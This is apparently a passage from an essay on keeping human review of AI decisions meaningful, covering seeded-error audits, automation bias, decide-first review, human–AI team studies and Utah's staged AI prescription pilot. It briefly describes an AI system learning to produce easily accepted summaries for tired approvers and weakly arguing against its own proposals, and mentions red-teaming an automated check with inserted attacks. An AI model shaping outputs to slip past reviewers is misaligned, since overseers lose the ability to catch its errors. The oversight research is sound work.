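When overrides fall, a steady catch rate suggests that the proposer has improved, while a falling catch rate suggests that review has been lost. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching whether disagreement with an AI agent declines over time, as a possible sign that people are giving in to it. That measure alone would not distinguish the two cases, because disagreement would decline in both.

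The two changes can also happen together. If the system made only 20 errors and officers caught 24% of them, about 15 would get through, fewer than the original 20, even though review had weakened.

The catch rate can also fall without the officers getting any worse at checking. Suppose half the system's errors are obvious and half are subtle, and officers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. If an update removes all the obvious errors, the catch rate for real errors drops from 60% to 30%. The office therefore needs seeded errors of constant difficulty to track its officers' performance, and new ones modelled on the system's recent errors to estimate what share of real errors they now catch.

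The mix of cases also affects the catch rate. If officers catch 80% of errors in personal loans and 40% in business loans, and errors divide equally between the two, the overall catch rate is 60%. It falls to 50% if business loans account for three-quarters of the errors. Comparing each type of loan separately shows that the officers' performance hasn't changed. Similarly, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that if an audit deliberately samples some cases more than others, analysts must weight the results to match the real mix.

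The office should treat a new model, a changed cut-off or a redesigned screen as a break in the series. Running the old and new versions on the same 200 closed files shows how many recommendations differ, and a new round of seeds shows whether officers notice the new version's errors. The EDPS checklist calls for reassessing the oversight procedure after every system update, because a change in the system's logic can make reviewers' training obsolete.

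The average catch rate can also fall when experienced officers leave, even if those who stay are as careful as ever. Tracking the same officers over time separates this effect from a decline in care, but either one leaves the bank less protected.

### Signs outside single decisions

An office can pass its monthly tests while losing the ability to manage without the system. It helps to count the people who have recently done the whole task well unaided. The EDPS checklist recommends periodically testing operators without the system. Research on colonoscopy hasn't established that such skills decline, so a bank should measure them rather than assume a loss. If only two officers can still assess a business loan from the accounts, the bank can't run many blind second decisions or cope with a long system failure.

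Records of independent judgement may also disappear as officers stop adding their own calculations to files or increasingly repeat the system's wording in their notes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether the agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire.

Supervisors can take real authority away from a careful approver. Suppose officers refuse 60% of wrong proposals, but managers reverse 80% of those refusals. The office stops only 12% of the wrong proposals, and better training for officers would hardly help. According to EDPS, some local managers in Poland's job centres discouraged or banned changes to the computed profiles because they feared scrutiny from above. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes tracking how often reviewers escalate cases and whether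 they could change the outcome.

Errors found late are another warning sign. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for random samples of AI-produced work, how severe each defect was and whether someone found it during review, before release or after release. A bank could keep similar records for its loans. If a growing share of known errors were found only after the bank had paid out the loans, review would probably have become less effective, though the bank might also have become better at finding old mistakes.

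### When monitoring goes wrong

Approvers can learn to recognise planted cases. Riz à Porta notes that airport screeners have sometimes spotted planted threats because they looked artificial, which makes the screeners' scores meaningless. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell from the data whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90%. A bank could also ask officers which files they think were planted, and replace the planted files if the officers guess much better than chance.

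Seeding can make people less careful with real cases. Buser and colleagues warn that an airport screener who learns that a bag contained no planted threat may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. An officer who takes a real forged invoice for another test would make a similar mistake. Occasional tests disguised as ordinary work help guard against this.

If managers reward a high override rate, approvers can raise it by refusing good proposals. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as a target. The EDPS checklist suggests override frequency as a performance indicator, which creates this risk unless the office also tracks wrongly refused proposals. The Dutch regulator's draft treated the rejection rate more cautiously, as a starting point for investigation.

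Punishing individuals for poor results is especially risky because luck has a large effect on small samples. Suppose 12 officers each have a true catch rate of 60% and each sees 20 seeds. There is about an even chance that at least one will catch eight or fewer and look much worse than the rest. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted threats per screener gave scores reliable enough for a first indication. They recommend a higher standard when scores have consequences for the screener, and meeting that standard took an average of 214 threats. In the last half-year of their data, when screeners' scores were closer together, it took 324, and 82% of screeners hadn't seen that many.

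Such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers can reuse the data to judge performance. Officers who expect that have good reason to hide near misses and to treat every odd file as a trap. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should respond to failures by looking for causes in the system instead of for someone to blame. A bank could give managers only team results and let each officer see her own. If a team's catch rate fell, managers would first examine its caseload, its training and the evidence its officers see on screen.

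## Restoring human judgement or handing over openly

If the bank's measurements show that the system, not the loan officers, decides most close calls, the bank can change the procedure so that officers decide again, or it can announce that the system decides and pay for other safeguards. The right choice may differ between types of loan.

### Asking for a judgement first

If the officer records an amount before she sees the system's proposal of £25,000, the proposal can't anchor her first figure, and the bank gets a record of every disagreement.

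The best-known test is an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some conditions, people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In others, they first had to either give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click to ask for the suggestion. The researchers call these designs "cognitive forcing".

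| Choosing the ingredient to replace | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion after a forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing steps made people follow fewer wrong suggestions, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without an AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that they also relied on the AI slightly less when it was right. Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion worked no better than waiting for it or clicking to see it. People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who enjoy demanding thought gained most from them.

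Newer results are mixed. Making their own judgement first gave trainee teachers some protection against misleading advice, but it did not help the physicians who classified heart sounds. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate from tissue images, saw an AI's estimate, and then gave a final answer. In those final answers, the experts' own estimates had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had 0.41. Under time pressure the weights were 0.50 and 0.48, so the AI's estimates had almost as much influence as the experts' own.

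People seem less likely to adopt an AI's answer when they are more confident in their own first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 participants. The odds that a participant adopted the AI's answer fell by about 42% with each additional point on a five-point confidence scale, after allowing for who was right. If this small exploratory result holds, having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer protects their confident mistakes as well as their confident good judgement.

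Reading the file before seeing the number may help even if the officer writes nothing down. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), a number pulled people's estimates towards it more strongly when they saw it before the background information than after.

Decide-first review takes much longer than an ordinary check. If an unaided decision takes 40 minutes and an ordinary check takes ten, 1,000 files need about 667 hours instead of 167. Using decide-first review only for the 200 closest calls brings the total to about 267 hours. Buçinca and colleagues also favour using such steps selectively. But if the system chooses which files count as close, it gains authority over which ones get an independent judgement.

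### Changing what reaches the approver

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues collected about two dozen remedies, including decide-first review, in a position paper. They drew most of them from earlier research and tested none themselves.

One of their recommendations is to ask for fewer, larger approvals. An agent would finish a logical unit of work and present all of it for review, instead of asking about each step. Claude Code users are more willing to reject plans than commands, which fits this idea, though nobody assigned the two kinds of approval at random. But larger approvals can hide details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan can't catch an error in one of its commands, and that an agent that asks for approval after an irreversible action is only notifying its user. The bank could let its system collect documents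 and draft terms freely, then require one careful approval before any money moves.

Faas and colleagues report that workshop participants who checked an AI's grades preferred to focus on borderline answers and the AI's known weaknesses rather than check everything. The workshops didn't measure whether this approach caught more errors.

There is better evidence for giving approvers independent information, from the radiologists who saw patients' histories and the Allegheny County workers who had heard the calls. For the café loan, the officer could look at bank statements that the system hadn't selected, or phone the owner. Both take time, and phoning also depends on the officer knowing what to ask.

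For close calls, the approver could see the strongest case for each option. The researchers who ran the coin-flip trial recommend this, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest presenting alternatives at important decisions, but neither group has tested whether this lowers the flip rate. The officer would have twice as much to read. A system might make a weak case for the option it did not propose, so the bank may need a colleague or a separate system to write the opposing case.

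Approvers may also need to learn how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed 74 studies and found somewhat better joint results where participants received such feedback. Explanations were associated with better results when people also got feedback and worse results when they didn't. The studies being compared differed in other ways, so the feedback may not be the cause.

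### Practice, time and paperwork

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that approvers regularly do the whole task without AI, so that someone still understands the work well enough to oversee it. This is a sensible precaution, but its effect on catch rates is untested, and it is unclear how quickly experienced people lose the skills they need. Approvers can practise on closed files to avoid depriving customers of good advice, though the bank still pays for the hours.

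Laboratory evidence supports protecting approvers' time. The pathology experts relied more on the AI when rushed, and people in the early flight simulations noticed automation failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only job. Giving approvers more time requires more staff or fewer files. At 2,400 proposals a week, the bank would need ten officers who did nothing but review them. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks and shared shifts.

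Requiring equal paperwork would make approving a loan as laborious as refusing it, but the effect may be modest. In the earlier model, the officer checks only when the system is wrong more than about 4.1% of the time. Removing the whole penalty for refusing lowers that threshold to about 3.3%, so she still wouldn't check a system with a 2% error rate. If each form took two minutes, approving 1,000 loans would take another 33 hours.

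The forms could also let outsiders examine decisions. Lumbroso notes that Virginia didn't require judges to record their discretionary choices about risk scores in a way others could assess. Only a later statistical study revealed the racial pattern in those choices. Requiring people to state the condition that would have changed each decision might expose such a pattern sooner, but this too is a proposal.

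### The case for open delegation

All of these remedies assume that the approver can add something. The evidence for that is weaker than the popularity of human approval suggests.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They compared people working with an AI against people alone, and against either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. They measured the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual results vary.

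| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as an approver does.

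In one experiment in the analysis, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On another task in the same experiment, classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

Even with newer AI, people and AI together can do worse than the better of the two alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in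 clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of clinicians using language models, also found that clinicians with AI didn't always outperform the AI alone.

These averages don't settle what a particular bank should do, because results varied enormously between experiments and average accuracy can give a rare, disastrous error the same weight as a trivial one. An officer who slightly lowers the average score but stops one ruinous loan may be worth keeping. The bank also has to compare officers alone, the system alone and the two together on its own files to find out which works best there.

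If the system or an automated check does better than a human approver, as Claude Code's check did by catching 89% of dangerous commands, a person who approves in name only adds delay and gives managers a false sense of security. An officer who spends one minute signing each of 1,000 loans uses nearly 17 hours, enough time to audit 100 of them properly. From those audits, the bank would at least learn how often the system is wrong.

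Approvals given without reading the proposal can also mislead developers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a system trained on approvals from tired people may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to accept.

Engineers can also repair an automated check and test it again on the same cases. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, then strengthened its check against the attacks that succeeded. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

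### Reasons to keep a human decision

An accurate system can't settle a disagreement about whose interests should count, such as how to weight large and small farms in the coin-flip trial, and neither can a person who signs whatever the agent favours. The cooperative's board could debate the weighting once, publish its rule and let the system apply it. People would then decide the disputed question without having to approve every calculation.

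An automated checker may also make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose the bank's system makes 20 errors in 1,000 proposals and a second system catches 89% of them, so about two get through. If half the errors come from forged invoices that neither system can detect, and the checker catches 89% of the rest, about 11 get through. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) caution that models from different families can make similar errors, so buying the checker from another company may not solve this. A human approver who reads the same forged invoice may also miss the forgery.

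People are also useful when a case is unlike those the system usually handles, such as a café whose sales fell because of roadworks. The bank can send an officer only these exceptions, where errors should be common enough to make checking worthwhile, and approve ordinary loans without her signature. However, the system may fail to recognise some exceptions. The bank could estimate how many it missed by auditing a random sample of the cases it did not refer.

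Customers need someone who can hear a challenge to an automated decision and reverse it, and the law often requires such a person. This review can happen after the decision, as long as the harm is still reversible and the reviewer has the customer's evidence. For a prison sentence or an emergency operation, a later appeal is a poor substitute for a careful decision beforehand.

The consequences of taking authority back are the hardest to estimate. If the bank reduces its ten reviewers to two and then finds a serious fault, those two can check only 480 of the week's 2,400 proposals. By then, customers may expect an answer in minutes, and new staff may never have assessed a loan unaided. Before it lets the other eight reviewers go, the bank should decide how many applications it could refuse, delay or process by hand.

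### Utah's staged transfer

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot that transfers authority over some prescriptions from physicians to an AI in planned stages. The AI, from the company Nolla Health, writes first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

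The contract, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months from the launch. Nolla can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output, and all parties must sign any change to the safety protocol. The state and the company have therefore said openly who is responsible when the physician has a smaller role.

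More detail about how a stage might end is available from an earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that reviewers score disagreements between the AI and the physician for risk, and that the system must show consistent safety before it advances. The letter sets no numerical standard. Doctronic reports monthly, and the state can change or cancel the pilot.

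In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The department refused, partly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That reason won't apply once the first stage ends. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that staged pilots make human review occasional instead of continuous. Staged pilots are designed to do this, so the dispute is about how much evidence justifies each step.

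A hundred patients provide rather little evidence. If physicians caught every serious error and found none among 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. If they caught only 60% of such errors, it could be nearly 5%. If they caught every error and found none among 500 prescriptions, the rate could be no higher than 0.6%, at the same confidence. Agreement between physician and AI is also weak evidence if the physician sees the AI's choice first.

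Before the first step, Nolla should measure what share of seeded errors its reviewers catch, and have some patients assessed by physicians who haven't seen the AI's choice. The AI's serious errors should be no more common than those of physicians working alone. Before moving to weekly samples, Nolla needs to follow patients for long enough to see side effects, and test whether the AI refers unusual cases. It would need new evidence for patients who differ from the first 500, or for a new version of the model. Physicians who review the prescriptions shouldn't earn more by approving them, a safeguard that Mitchell and colleagues call role separation.

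The conditions for restoring full physician review should also be written down before the transfer. Suppose an acceptable error rate is 1% and physicians check 20 prescriptions a week. A rule that restores full review after three errors in four weeks would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. If the error rate rose to 5%, the rule would detect the increase within four weeks about 77% of the time. A single serious injury should trigger an immediate pause. These safeguards work only if enough physicians remain available to resume full review.

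### Choosing an arrangement

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval only after an agent has shown that it is reliable. The evidence on approvers suggests also considering whether the person can check the proposal and whether people disagree about what a good result is. The table applies all of these factors to some typical decisions as a starting point. An organisation should replace the table's assumptions with its own measurements.

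| Decision | Stakes | Can someone undo it? | Can an approver check it? | Disagreement over values | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a project file | Low | Yes | Yes | Little | The system decides and people audit samples |
| Prescribing an acne cream | Moderate | Usually | Yes, with the patient's history | Little | Transfer in stages, with written conditions for going back |
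| Deleting a customer database | High | No | Yes | Little | An automated check, then approval by someone with time and independent evidence |
| Acting on a forecast nobody can verify | High | No | No | Little | Wait for better evidence or find a reversible first step |
| Weighting farms in an evaluation | Moderate | Yes | There is no single right answer | Much | People choose the rule openly and the system applies it |
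| Sentencing an offender | High | Only partly | Only partly | Much | A judge hears both sides and records a view before seeing any recommendation |
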